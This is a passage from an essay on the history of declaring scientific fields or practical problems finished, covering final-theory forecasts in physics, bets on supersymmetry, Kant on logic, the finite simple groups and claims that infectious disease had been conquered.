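This shows, in Rescher's terms, how far physicists can be from predictive completeness even in a domain whose laws they know. Hawking said much the same in 1980, when he noted that nobody had reduced human behaviour to applied mathematics. None of this counts against Dirac or Carroll, who claimed only that the laws were known.

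### Forecasts of a final theory

Hawking began his 1980 lecture with a cautionary example. He said that Max Born told a group of visitors to Göttingen in the late 1920s that "physics, as we know it, will be over in six months". Dirac had just found his equation for the electron, and physicists expected a similar one for the proton, the only other particle then thought to be elementary. The discoveries of the neutron and of nuclear forces soon showed that this expectation and Born's reported prediction were wrong. The quote is hearsay, since Hawking was repeating it about fifty years later and gave no source.

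Hawking put his hopes in supergravity, which combines Einstein's gravity with supersymmetry, the idea that every known kind of particle has a partner of a different type. Calculations in quantum gravity tend to give infinite answers, and in supergravity many of the infinities cancel. Hawking favoured the largest version, *N* = 8, which has a fixed list of particles and perhaps no adjustable numbers. It couldn't account for all the particles experimenters had found, so he had to suppose that many of them, including quarks, were made of something smaller.

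Hawking's argument also depended on physicists being close to the most basic layer of matter. They had found atoms, then electrons around a nucleus, then protons and neutrons within it, then quarks, at energies running from 0.03 eV to 10⁹ eV. Hawking thought that gravity would end the sequence at 10²⁸ eV, where space should stop being smooth. Experiments had by then reached about 10¹⁰ eV. The known layers were on average three or four powers of ten apart, and at that spacing about five more would fit in the unexplored range. Hawking conceded that it might seem naive to expect only one or two.

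The reprint of Hawking's 1980 lecture gives no odds of finding a complete theory, though many accounts say he gave even odds that year. Its deadline is loose, "say, by the end of the century" in one place and within the lifetime of some of his readers in another. The figure comes from *Science in the Next Millennium*, his talk at the White House in March 1998. He recalled having given a 50-50 chance of success within twenty years, admitted that the final theory seemed about as far away as before, and gave the same odds for the next twenty. He repeated those odds in Toronto that April, and the American Physical Society (APS) reported him giving them again in 1999. *Stephen William Hawking CH CBE*, a memoir by Carr, Ellis and colleagues (2020), dates his death to 14 March 2018, when the twenty years from the White House talk were ending and physicists still had no confirmed complete theory.

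Neither of his predictions came true. But a forecaster who gives even odds on two separate occasions should expect both predictions to fail about a quarter of the time, so we can infer little about his judgement from this record. Quoting him without the odds makes his predictions seem much more foolish.

By then Hawking was having doubts about the goal. In the Toronto talk, which survives in summary as *The Theory of Everything*, he compared physics to mapping the earth. No single flat map covers the whole globe, so an atlas uses several that agree where they overlap, and describing the laws of nature might require a similar set of theories. In 2002 he said he had changed his mind about whether an ultimate theory exists.

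Part of Hawking's reasoning was an analogy with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, if a procedure can list them, leaves some true statements unprovable. That alone wouldn't stop physicists from finding all the laws. Laws can be complete even if some of their consequences are out of reach, just as chess players know all the rules without knowing who wins with perfect play. Hawking said this wasn't the kind of incompleteness he meant. His more physical argument was that a theory takes up room in the universe it describes. Storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. A theory that gives exact values at every point of space would need an infinite density of information, which this limit rules out. He suggested, from experience and analogy, that even a version of the theory that respected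 the limit would probably be incomplete.

The British chemist Peter Atkins was bolder than Hawking. In *The Creation* (1981), quoted in Horgan's Scientific American essay *The Delusion of Scientific Omniscience*, he wrote that fundamental science "might be completed within a generation". If a generation is about thirty years, that period ended around 2011 with fundamental science still incomplete. Atkins hedged this forecast with "might", but he did not hedge his next claim, that complete knowledge was "just within our grasp".

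In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Weinberg hoped for something narrower. As the same essay quotes him, a final theory would end only "a certain kind of science", the search for principles that have no deeper explanation. He placed much of his hope in a giant collider under construction in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993. No one has found a final theory, but Weinberg set no date in the quoted passage, so his hope has not failed.

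### Bets on supersymmetry and a Nobel Prize

Some physicists bet on these hopes, and to do so they had to state a deadline and a test. In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that no unified theory of all the forces would earn anyone a Nobel Prize by 2020. The official wording, in The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, lists superstring theory and membrane theory as candidates. The foundation ran the wager, and each man put up $1,000 for charity. The 2019 physics prize went to work on cosmology and planets around other stars, and Horgan won.

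Horgan's *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet* reprints his and Kaku's original arguments. Kaku expected that indirect evidence might be found for string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN might produce supersymmetric partner particles, dark matter might consist of them, and detectors might pick up quantum effects in gravitational waves. He also thought someone might solve the theory mathematically, since it had a breakthrough every eight to ten years and was due two more by 2020. Horgan argued that an accelerator able to reach the scale of the strings would have to be 1,000 light years around, and that the Nobel judges insist on experimental proof.

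Horgan's argument predicted the prize outcome better, but a Nobel Prize is a slow indicator of whether a theory is right. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and the prize for it came in 2013, a year after CERN found the particle. Even a correct unified theory published in 2005 could easily have missed the deadline. The physicist Lee Smolin, who had considered taking the other side of the bet, objected to using the prize as the test. He also disputed Horgan's claim that physicists had no good ideas for getting evidence. Some models of quantum gravity predicted small violations of relativity, which astronomers could look for in gamma rays from distant explosions. Observations ruled those models out over the next fifteen years.

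The bets on supersymmetry were more directly about physics. According to Physics World's *Michio Kaku loses superstring Nobel bet*, twenty physicists bet in 2000 that experimenters would detect it within ten years, and twenty-four bet against. The losers eventually paid in cognac. Quanta Magazine (2016) reports that Hawking watched the settlement and said he would have voted no. In 1998 he had told his White House audience that he expected CERN to confirm supersymmetry "eventually", which doesn't strictly contradict a no vote on a bet with a deadline. The Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek also lost a $1,000 bet to the physicist Garrett Lisi. Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016) notes that they had extended the deadline by a year because of delays at the collider.

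These bets all failed for much the same reason, which is that no partner particles or other experimental support had been found, so they count as far fewer than three independent failures. They don't rule out string theory, and forecasters still give it some chance of success. The community estimate for Metaculus' *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded for work in string theory before 2050* is 13 per cent.

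### Arguing from discarded theories

Missed deadlines show that a final theory is hard to find. Some philosophers have a more general reason for doubting that today's fundamental theories are the last word. The usual argument on the other side, from Hilary Putnam, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Larry Laudan attacked this inference in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), with a list of theories that had been successful in their day. Philosophers have since turned his list into an induction:

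1. Many past theories explained and predicted things successfully.
2. Later scientists concluded that central parts of those theories referred to nothing real, such as the ether or caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat.
3. Today's theories rest on the same sort of success.
4. So many of today's theories are probably wrong about what exists.

Laudan guessed that for every successful old theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something, there were half a dozen whose terms don't. That implies that the terms of one in seven successful theories refer, but he didn't get this figure by sampling. He picked theories that supported his argument, which was reasonable for showing that success doesn't guarantee truth but is a poor way to estimate how often successful theories are true.

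The equations have also lasted better than the accounts of what they describe. Physicists dropped the ether and kept Maxwell's equations. Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, points out that the quantum theory of electromagnetism contains Maxwell's theory as a limiting case, and is itself a limiting case of a theory that includes the weak nuclear force. Laudan's list is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the world ultimately consists of fields than against the claim that the field equations give the right answers below 10¹¹ eV, which is the only one Carroll needs.

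Kyle Stanford made a different argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), about theories that nobody has thought of:

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have ruled out the alternatives.
2. This works only if the right theory is among the alternatives they considered.
3. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well, and that their successors went on to accept.
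4. So there are probably unconceived theories today that fit the present evidence as well as the accepted ones do.

The physics of 1900 supports his third premise. Kelvin considered several solutions to the specific heat problem, but not the possibility that energy comes in discrete amounts.

In *How the growth of science ends theory change* (2011), Ludwig Fahrbach replied to the induction by arguing that scientists have done at least 80 per cent of all scientific work since 1950, and that the most successful theories have been stable throughout that time. If the total amount of work doubles every twenty years, it doubled three times between 1950 and 2010, so only an eighth of the work done by 2010 dates from before 1950. Nearly all the discarded theories on Laudan's list come from that early portion. Measuring the history of science by the amount of work instead of by years makes theories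 look robust rather than fragile.

But a physicist in 1900 could have used the same arithmetic. With the same doubling time, seven-eighths of all work up to then dated from after 1840, and Newton's laws had survived all of it. Fahrbach's reply is convincing only if recent tests are more demanding as well as more numerous. They clearly are for some theories. For example, the calculated and measured magnetism of the electron agree to about one part in a trillion. The volume of research is weaker evidence, because most published work applies accepted theories without testing them severely.

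Stanford's argument also applies to Carroll, who argues by ruling out alternatives. Carroll's alternatives are that the known fields behave differently than physicists think or that there are more fields. These are the only possibilities within quantum field theory, so an unconceived alternative would have to come from outside it. To refute his claim, that alternative would also have to break one of Weinberg's four assumptions strongly enough to show up at everyday energies, yet weakly enough that no experiment so far has detected it. This restriction doesn't apply to a new final theory for the interior of a black hole, because nobody has done an experiment there.

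## Claims that a field has run out of questions

Physicists who called their subject nearly finished usually meant that they knew its laws. Philosophers and other scientists have claimed that logic, mathematics, astronomy and molecular biology were running out of questions, or at least of questions worth asking. All four fields later grew enormously. But explorers have run out of continents to find, and chemists have found every element lighter than uranium.

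### Logic in 1787

Kant thought logic looked finished because it had not advanced in the two thousand years since Aristotle. The few improvements he acknowledged concerned "the elegance rather than the certainty of the science". Recent authors had added chapters on imagination and wit, but he considered those psychology.

Some logicians had been trying to advance logic. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had hoped for a calculus that would let people check arguments by manipulating signs, without thinking about what the signs meant. In the 1760s Gottfried Ploucquet and Johann Heinrich Lambert each built a partial version, and Lemanski describes the public quarrel that followed. Ploucquet declared that Lambert's calculus didn't work and that his own fell short of Leibniz's vision. August Friedrich Bök, who published the quarrel's documents in 1766, concluded that such a calculus was probably beyond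 human ability. He compared it to the philosopher's stone, the squaring of the circle and the perpetual motion machine.

Bök's only evidence against a logical calculus was that some very able people had failed to produce one. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses, and perpetual motion would break the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody found a comparable obstacle to a logical calculus. Boole published a working one in 1847, and Frege published a much more powerful one, the *Begriffsschrift*, in 1879.

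Aristotle's logic deals mainly with sentences that relate one class of things to another, such as "all horses are animals". It has no good way to handle "everyone trusts someone". That sentence can mean that each person trusts somebody or other, or that everyone trusts the same person. In modern notation, these are ∀*x*∃*y* *T*(*x*,*y*) and ∃*y*∀*x* *T*(*x*,*y*), where *T*(*x*,*y*) means that *x* trusts *y*. The order of ∀ and ∃ matters a great deal in mathematics. For every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Frege gave rules for reasoning with such sentences.

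In 1787, Kant claimed that logic appeared to be complete because it had not changed since Aristotle. He could have tested this by trying to rewrite a page of Euclid using only Aristotle's rules. The attempt would have failed, because mathematicians since Euclid had been making inferences that those rules don't cover.

### Mathematics in 1754 and 1781

In his 1754 book *Pensées sur l'interprétation de la nature*, Diderot said he would almost dare to promise that within a hundred years Europe would not have three great "geometers", meaning mathematicians in general. He thought the science would stop where Leonhard Euler, Jean d'Alembert and their contemporaries had left it, and that their works would survive like the pyramids.

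Diderot thought mathematics was like a game, with rules fixed by convention, and that it gave no precise results about the world without experiments. He didn't argue that mathematicians had solved their problems. He also thought that a new science attracts crowds of people because it brings fame, and that they quickly push it about as far as it can go. Discoveries then become harder, only the very best still win admiration, and everyone else moves to a more fashionable subject. He saw this happening to mathematics, as readers turned to ethics, literature, natural history and experimental physics. He expected experimental physics to reach a limit too, when it stopped being useful, but not for several centuries.

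Diderot's forecast is unusually easy to check because he gave a number and a deadline. Europe's living mathematicians in 1854 included Gauss, Augustin-Louis Cauchy, Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet and Karl Weierstrass. That year Boole published *The Laws of Thought*, and in June Bernhard Riemann gave the lecture that introduced the kind of geometry Einstein later used for gravitation. The forecast was wrong, and so was Diderot's belief that abstract mathematics had little to offer physics.

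Joseph-Louis Lagrange, one of the century's greatest mathematicians, was gloomy about mathematics for a different reason. In a letter to d'Alembert, which *Mathematics and the Exact Sciences* dates to 21 September 1781, he compared mathematics to a mine that might have become too deep to work, and said physics and chemistry offered richer ore that was easier to reach. He added, in the translation in MacTutor's *Joseph-Louis Lagrange (1736-1813)*, that geometry might one day have the same place in the academies that the chairs of Arabic had in the universities. Bernard de Fontenelle had expressed the same worry in 1699.

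English versions of Lagrange's letter differ in strength. In MacTutor the mine "might have to be abandoned", while in *Mathematics and the Exact Sciences* it will be necessary to abandon it sooner or later. Both versions make this conditional on nobody finding new veins. Mathematicians did find them, so the condition was never met. Lagrange appears to predict the end of mathematics outright only when the quotation omits the "unless".

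About ten years before 1781, Lagrange asked why formulas exist for solving equations up to the fourth degree, and studied what happens to certain expressions when an equation's solutions trade places. Around 1830, Évariste Galois turned the study of such rearrangements into the beginnings of group theory. So in 1781 Lagrange already had some of the material for a new branch of mathematics, but neither he nor anyone else could have included its problems in an estimate of what remained.

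### Astronomy in 1887

Collections of bad predictions often include a remark by the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, usually dated 1888: "We are probably nearing the limit of all we can know about astronomy." Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that people always quote these words without a source. Newcomb did say something close to them, and *Newcomb looked to astronomy's future* (Carter and Carter, 2010) traces the remark to his speech at the opening of an observatory at Syracuse University on 18 November 1887. A journal printed the speech early the next year.

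Newcomb began by saying that it would be too much to confidently claim that the age of great discoveries had passed in any science. He then said that astronomers nevertheless "do appear to be fast reaching the limits of our knowledge", but added that there was still a great deal to learn. Carter and Carter argue that he meant only the old astronomy of cataloguing celestial objects and computing their motions. Two paragraphs later he spoke warmly of the new study of starlight with the spectroscope, and wondered whether the spectrum of Sirius would change as the star aged.

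That is a fair defence against the charge that Newcomb failed to foresee astrophysics, but his claim was still wrong, because the old astronomy also had plenty left to find. In 1927 Jan Oort used the measured motions of stars to show that the Milky Way rotates. Newcomb also said in the speech that astronomers had already reduced all the motions of the heavenly bodies to one law, Newton's law of gravitation. He knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit that law, because he had recalculated the discrepancy in 1882. In 1887 he seems to have thought of it as a leftover problem, when it was evidence for a different theory. He later began to doubt Newton's law because of it.

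### Molecular biology in the 1960s

Stent had more inside knowledge of his field than anyone else in this group except Lagrange. He belonged to the physicist Max Delbrück's circle, which studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to find out how genes work. In a 1968 article in Science, and then in his book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969), he argued that the great days of molecular biology were over. He divided its history into periods. *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* dates the romantic phase from 1938 to 1952, the dogmatic phase from 1953 to 1963, and the academic phase from then on.

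His personal hopes help explain the verdict. In *Gunther Stent*, a short autobiography, Stent (1998) recalled that he went into biology at 22 because Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* had persuaded him that genes might reveal "other laws of physics". James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953, and by 1961 biologists knew in outline how cells copy a gene into RNA and use the RNA to build a protein. All of this was ordinary chemistry and revealed no new laws of physics, and Stent wrote that romantic molecular biology had been "killed by success".

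Delbrück and the chemist Richard Dickerson reviewed the book side by side. Delbrück denied that anyone in the phage group had really believed that new laws would turn up, and said the possibility had motivated only a few of them. He summarised Stent's case for the end of science as follows:

- Chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left.
- Physics had no natural end, but experiments were getting too expensive and their purpose less clear.
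- Mathematics had no end either, but evolution might not have equipped human brains for what came next.
- Once people had overcome hunger, cold and disease, further research would become less and less useful.

Dickerson complained that Stent was inconsistent in saying that biology would end because its subject was finite and physics would end because its subject was infinite. In his better objection, he imagined a Stone Age agricultural adviser who measured progress by the number of new species people had domesticated. After the first rush of sheep, goats and beans, the adviser would have concluded that progress was over. He could not have counted writing or metalworking, because nobody had yet thought of them.

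Part of what proved Stent wrong already existed when he gave the lectures behind his book, in 1967 and 1968. Biologists had discovered DNA ligase, an enzyme that joins pieces of DNA, in 1967. As *Drawing on the Past to Shape the Future of Synthetic Yeast Research* recounts, Hamilton Smith isolated an enzyme in 1970 that cuts DNA at a specific site, and in 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used such tools to move genes into bacteria. The method works like this:

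1. A cutting enzyme recognises a short sequence of DNA letters and cuts wherever it occurs. Some of these enzymes leave a short loose tail at each cut end. Janet Mertz's discovery that one enzyme does this made the work much simpler, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.
2. Two pieces of DNA cut by the same enzyme have matching tails, so they stick together even if they come from different species.
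3. Ligase seals the join.
4. If one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, a bacterium can take up the combined ring and copy the foreign gene every time it divides.

Before gene cloning, as *Historical Perspective, Development and Applications of Next-Generation Sequencing in Plant Virology* explains, the only DNA samples that researchers could try to sequence came from viruses. Cloning let them make as many copies as they liked of almost any gene, and in 1977 Frederick Sanger and Walter Gilbert published practical ways to sequence DNA. *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine* describes how all genes in all organisms suddenly became open to study. Biologists then discovered new processes such as splicing, in which a cell cuts stretches out of the middle of a gene's RNA copy and joins the rest. They had worked out the rules of heredity mostly in bacteria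 and their viruses, where genes interrupted by such stretches are rare, so they had little reason to suspect that most human genes are interrupted.

Genotopia's "Recombinant Gold" teaser calls Stent's forecast one of the most spectacularly inaccurate in modern science. That description fits his claim that biology would soon have no deep problems, but his narrower claim about the mechanism of heredity has held up much better. DNA copies itself as Watson and Crick proposed, and the account of the genetic code has needed only small amendments.

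### Continents and elements

The search for new continents ended because the earth's surface is finite and people eventually looked at all of it. Cook and others searched the oceans by ship, and aircraft and satellites later covered the places ships couldn't reach. As the search progressed, the largest pieces of land left to find became smaller. Antarctica, sighted in 1820, covers about 14 million square kilometres. Severnaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago that a Russian expedition found in 1913, covers about 37,000. Canadian airmen recorded Prince Charles Island, which is slightly larger than Cyprus, in 1948, although Inuit probably knew of it already. In 1976 analysts used satellite images to find a new island off Labrador that measured about 25 metres by 45.

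This closure applies only to dry land. Nobody has surveyed most of the seabed in comparable detail, which is one reason geologists could still propose Zealandia as a continent in 2017.

Chemists took longer to get a reliable test of whether any elements remained to be found. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements in a table and left gaps for some he thought were missing. By 1886, others had filled three of the gaps with elements that closely matched his descriptions. But his table had no place for what are now called the noble gases, and the discovery of argon in 1894 surprised chemists. The table also couldn't show how many rare earths, a group of very similar metals, were still undiscovered.

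Henry Moseley solved the problem in 1913 and 1914. When fast electrons hit an element, it gives off X-rays at characteristic frequencies. Moseley found that the frequency of the strongest line is nearly proportional to (*Z* − 1)², where *Z* is a whole number that rises by one from each element to the next. *Z* is now known to be the number of protons in the nucleus. The square root of the frequency therefore rises in nearly equal steps, and a double step means an element is missing. Because the number of protons is always whole, no element can lie between two whose values of *Z* differ by one.

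Under Moseley's numbering, the sequence of elements from hydrogen (1) to uranium (92) had seven gaps in 1914. Researchers filled the last, number 61, in 1945. The list up to uranium is now complete, and no later discovery can change that without overturning the basic physics of atoms. The number of naturally occurring elements is less definite, because uranium ores contain traces of neptunium and plutonium, and the total depends on how small a trace counts.

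### A method for answering every question in elementary geometry

Jolly told the young Planck that physics was approaching the completeness geometry had long had. About fifty years later, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed that a large part of geometry is complete. He found a procedure that determines, in a finite number of steps, whether any given statement in elementary geometry is true. He worked it out around 1930 and published it in full in 1948.

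The procedure uses coordinates to turn a statement about points, lines and circles into one about equations and inequalities between real numbers. Such a statement usually contains phrases like "for every number *x*" or "there is a number *x*". Tarski showed how to remove these phrases one at a time without changing whether the statement is true. For example, "there is an *x* such that *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" is true exactly when *b*² − 4*c* ≥ 0, which doesn't mention *x*. Removing all the phrases leaves a claim about particular numbers, such as 5 > 3, which anyone can check.

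Tarski's procedure is stronger than a complete list of known theorems, because it covers questions that nobody has asked yet. But its language can't express "is a whole number", so it can't state a theorem about polygons with any number of sides. If whole numbers are added, Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies and no such procedure exists. The number of steps also grows so fast that computers can't finish many interesting cases. For example, the procedure could in principle determine how many equal balls can touch another of the same size in five dimensions, but no computer could run it to the end.

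Tarski's decision method could in principle answer every question in elementary geometry, but it changed geometers' work little. By then, most of the questions that interested them either couldn't be expressed in the formal language it covered or were too large for it to handle in practice.

### The finite simple groups

The longest and best-documented closure in mathematics grew out of group theory, which Galois built on Lagrange's work. A group is a collection of operations that can be undone and can follow one another, such as the rotations that leave a shape looking the same. Many groups break down into smaller ones. The six rotations of a regular hexagon, for instance, combine a group of two and a group of three. Groups that don't break down any further, such as the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, are called simple. Every finite group is made from simple groups, roughly as every whole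 number is a product of primes, so mathematicians wanted a complete list of the finite simple groups.

The list they arrived at has four parts:

- the rotations of a polygon with a prime number of sides,
- the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce,
- sixteen further families, built from grids of numbers called matrices,
- 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

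The sporadic groups show how misleading a long period without discoveries can be. Émile Mathieu found five of them between 1861 and 1873. Zvonimir Janko found the sixth in 1965, and mathematicians discovered twenty more over about the next eleven years. A group theorist who declared the list complete in 1960 could have cited almost ninety years without a discovery, the same sort of evidence Kant had relied on, but would have missed 21 groups.

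To show that nothing was missing, mathematicians needed an argument about groups that nobody had found. They used one that starts by assuming the list is wrong:

1. Suppose that some simple group is not on the list, and take the smallest such group.
2. All smaller simple groups are then on the list, so the parts of this group consist of known pieces.
3. Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved in 1963, in 255 pages, that every simple group outside the polygon family has an even number of elements. It must therefore contain an operation that undoes itself when repeated, as a half-turn does.
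4. The operations that give the same result whether they come before or after this one form a smaller group, whose pieces are known by step 2. Richard Brauer had shown that this smaller group leaves only a limited number of possibilities for the whole.
5. For each form the smaller group could take, show that the whole group was on the list after all. This contradicts step 1, so the missing group doesn't exist.

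The proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to more than 10,000 pages, in several hundred papers by about a hundred mathematicians. Its last step split into a huge number of cases. Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished.

The proof classifying the finite simple groups was not yet complete. One large case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on an unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. Gorenstein believed that the manuscript settled the case, but Mason had never finished it, and other specialists came to see that part of the case remained unproved. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually started again and published a full treatment of about 1,200 pages in 2004. They found no new simple groups. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired a much smaller omission, caused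 by a mistake in an old calculation about one of Mathieu's groups.

Gorenstein had in effect announced that the list was complete and that mathematicians had proved it complete. The list has held up, but the proof remained unfinished for about twenty more years. His mistake differed from Kant's because specialists could say exactly where the gap was. The proof divided all possible groups into cases, and one case had no finished argument. Specialists could also tell when they had filled the gap.

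The complete list of finite simple groups did not finish group theory, because mathematicians can know every simple group and still know little about how they combine into larger groups. There are more than 49 billion different groups with 1,024 elements, and each is built from ten copies of the same simple group, the one with two elements.

### Detecting what nobody has thought of

People who wrongly declared a field exhausted judged what was left by the questions they already had. Stent saw that biologists were answering his questions about heredity, and Newcomb saw that the catalogues were filling up. Most of what came later answered questions that nobody had been asking, so a list of unsolved problems would have missed it.

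The claims of completeness that held up relied on tests that could reveal something nobody had imagined. Moseley's X-rays would show a double step where an element was missing, even if no chemist had suspected a gap. A ship crossing a stretch of ocean will run into any land in its path. The proof that the list of simple groups is complete starts with an arbitrary group and assumes only that it is not on the list.

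This distinction should rest on what people could have written down at the time, because it is easy to say in hindsight, after Frege, that logic had no proper test. In 1914 a chemist could have listed the atomic numbers of the seven missing elements, but in 1969 Stent could not have said how many mechanisms of heredity remained to be found, or what observation would show that there were none.

Human anatomy is a harder case because the body is finite and anatomists have dissected it systematically since Andreas Vesalius published his atlas in 1543. Nobody expects to find another organ as large as the liver, but researchers have announced several new structures in the past few years, for different reasons.

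Some of the additions are changes of definition. Surgeons had for centuries cut through the mesentery, the tissue that attaches the intestines to the back wall of the abdomen. In 2016 J. Calvin Coffey and Peter O'Leary argued that it is one continuous structure and should count as an organ.

Other structures were hard to see. In 2015 two teams reported lymphatic vessels in the membranes around the brains of mice, where textbooks said there were none, and researchers later confirmed them in people. The Italian anatomist Paolo Mascagni had described such vessels in 1787, but others did not believe him. In 2020 Dutch doctors using scans designed to find prostate cancer noticed a pair of salivary glands about four centimetres long behind the nose. Critics replied that these were clusters of small glands that anatomists already knew about.

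In the most awkward example, Szilvia Mezey, Jens Christoph Türp and colleagues in Basel described a third, deep layer of the masseter in 2021. The masseter is the muscle that bulges at the back of the cheek when a person clenches their teeth. Most textbooks gave it two layers, although a few older authors had mentioned a third and disagreed about where it was. The finding involved no new definition or new kind of scan, and the layer is visible to the naked eye in one of the body's most familiar muscles.

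Anatomists could list the structures of the body, but they never had a test for missing ones as strict as Moseley's. They had no rule for how small or how distinct a structure must be to count, and dissectors tend to look for what they have learned from textbooks to expect. Their record supports the claim that they have found nearly all the large structures of the body, but not that they have found every one.

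## Claims that a practical problem has been solved for good

The discovery of a chemical element is permanent, but a disease or a banking panic can return after people have brought it under control. Anyone who declares a practical problem solved for good is therefore predicting that it will not return, either because its cause is gone or because people will keep it under control.

Public health officials distinguish eradication from control, a difference Hinman (1966) explained in *How Much Control of Communicable Diseases?*, his presidential address to the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene. Eradication removes the infectious agent from the whole world, after which the work can stop. Control only keeps a disease rare, so the work and the expense continue forever.

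### Burnet's dull future

The Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet made the best-known declarations about infectious disease. When he rewrote his textbook on the subject after antibiotics arrived, Time magazine observed that at the time of the first version, doctors had understood many infections but had specific remedies for few. In the 1962 edition he announced "the virtual elimination of the infectious disease as a significant factor in social life". Ten years later, in an edition written with David White, he forecast that the future of infectious disease would be "very dull".

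Later writers usually leave out the conditions attached to the 1972 forecast. The fuller version in van Doorn (2014), *Emerging infectious diseases*, begins with the condition that "no major catastrophes occur". In *History in a Crisis*, the historian David S. Jones (2020) quotes Burnet and White's concession that a dangerous new disease might still appear in some "wholly unexpected" way, though they said they knew of no such case in the previous fifty years.

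Those conditions leave the forecast nearly empty, since it rules out dramatic events only if none happen. The evidence for it was also weak. The quiet period ran from 1922 to 1972, so it began just after the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed more Europeans than the First World War, according to *The rise and fall of infectious diseases*. Burnet knew that pandemic well, having led important research on influenza. The period was also less quiet than it looked. Geneticists have since compared strains of HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and concluded that it had been spreading among people in central Africa since the early twentieth century.

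Burnet sometimes limited his claim to rich countries. In *Novel interventions for the prevention and control of communicable diseases*, Salmon, Karani and Thomas (2026) quote him and White as saying that serious infection had virtually gone "at least in the affluent West". They think it not entirely fair to make Burnet the symbol of the period's optimism. The Office of Health Economics, a British research body, set the same limit in *Vaccination* (1974) and had figures to support its claim. At most 60 per cent of English children born in 1870 lived to the age of five, compared with 98 per cent a century later.

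### The speech that Stewart never gave

William Stewart was Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, from 1965 to 1969. He supposedly said that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases" because medicine had won its war against them. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, medical journals and congressional records and found no source for the remark. As with the remark wrongly credited to Kelvin, Stewart's real speeches suggest he held the opposite view.

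In 1967 Stewart told state health officers that "warning flags are still flying" over communicable disease. In September 1968, at the opening of a building at Johns Hopkins University, he said that health could no longer be measured "on the scale of microbiology" because chronic illnesses with many causes now mattered more. But he added that "a vigilant effort will always be required" against infections. He argued for a change of priorities and described the success against infection as control, not eradication.

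Spellberg and Taylor-Blake reconstruct how this became a declaration of victory:

1. Somebody who had not been at Johns Hopkins heard about the speech from people who remembered it, and passed on the story that Stewart had called infections marginal.
2. Speakers at a 1989 conference on emerging viruses in Washington used the story as an example of complacency. Stewart wasn't there to correct them.
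3. A Newsday journalist who reported on the conference put the phrase about closing the book in quotation marks, and said Stewart had spoken to Congress in 1969.
4. In a bestselling book of 1994, the same journalist removed the quotation marks and moved the occasion to the 1967 meeting of health officers. Her footnote cites a speech that contains nothing of the kind.

Other writers then had a footnote to copy. *Infectious disease emergence and global change* repeated the quotation as fact in 2012.

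Spellberg and Taylor-Blake do find evidence of the complacency. They cite statements from 1948 to the mid-1980s by other doctors, including a Nobel laureate, who thought infectious disease was finished. In *ASHE careers*, the epidemiologist David Weber recalls that the head of epidemiology at Harvard's School of Public Health advised him against specialising in infections, because "we know everything there is to know" about them. Like Planck's story about Jolly, this is a recollection that became worth telling because of later events.

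### HIV, drug resistance and COVID-19

American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981, nine years after the "very dull" forecast. UNAIDS estimates in *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) that the disease has killed 44.2 million people. Deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004 and had fallen to 570,000 by 2025, when 32.1 million people were taking drugs that suppress the virus. The disease is being controlled rather than eliminated, and that control depends on continued funding. International funding for the HIV response fell by 18 per cent in 2025, and UNAIDS warns in *Funding cuts put uneven HIV progress in Asia and the Pacific* (2026) that such cuts could bring the epidemic back.

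Bacteria have meanwhile become harder to kill. An international collaboration estimated in The Lancet in 2024 that antibiotic resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic was deadlier. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates that 22.1 million more people died from 2020 to 2023 than expected, about three times the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. The larger figure includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care.

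Burnet's 1962 claim that infectious disease was no longer a significant factor in social life failed, even in the affluent West. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and governments closed schools and banned gatherings. But most of the improvement that had impressed him lasted. In 2021, the worst year of the pandemic, deaths worldwide were 17.9 per cent above the expected level, and child mortality in rich countries stayed far below its 1870 level.

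Burnet also had no way to show that new diseases would stop appearing. Van Doorn counts about 1,400 known human pathogens, 60 per cent of which reach people from animals. Among emerging infections the share is 73 per cent. Even a perfect vaccine against every known human disease would leave people exposed to new pathogens from animals.

### Smallpox

The smallpox virus lived only in people. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, and patients rarely infected others before they looked ill. Survivors were immune for life. One dose of vaccine protected a person for years and left a scar that inspectors could check.

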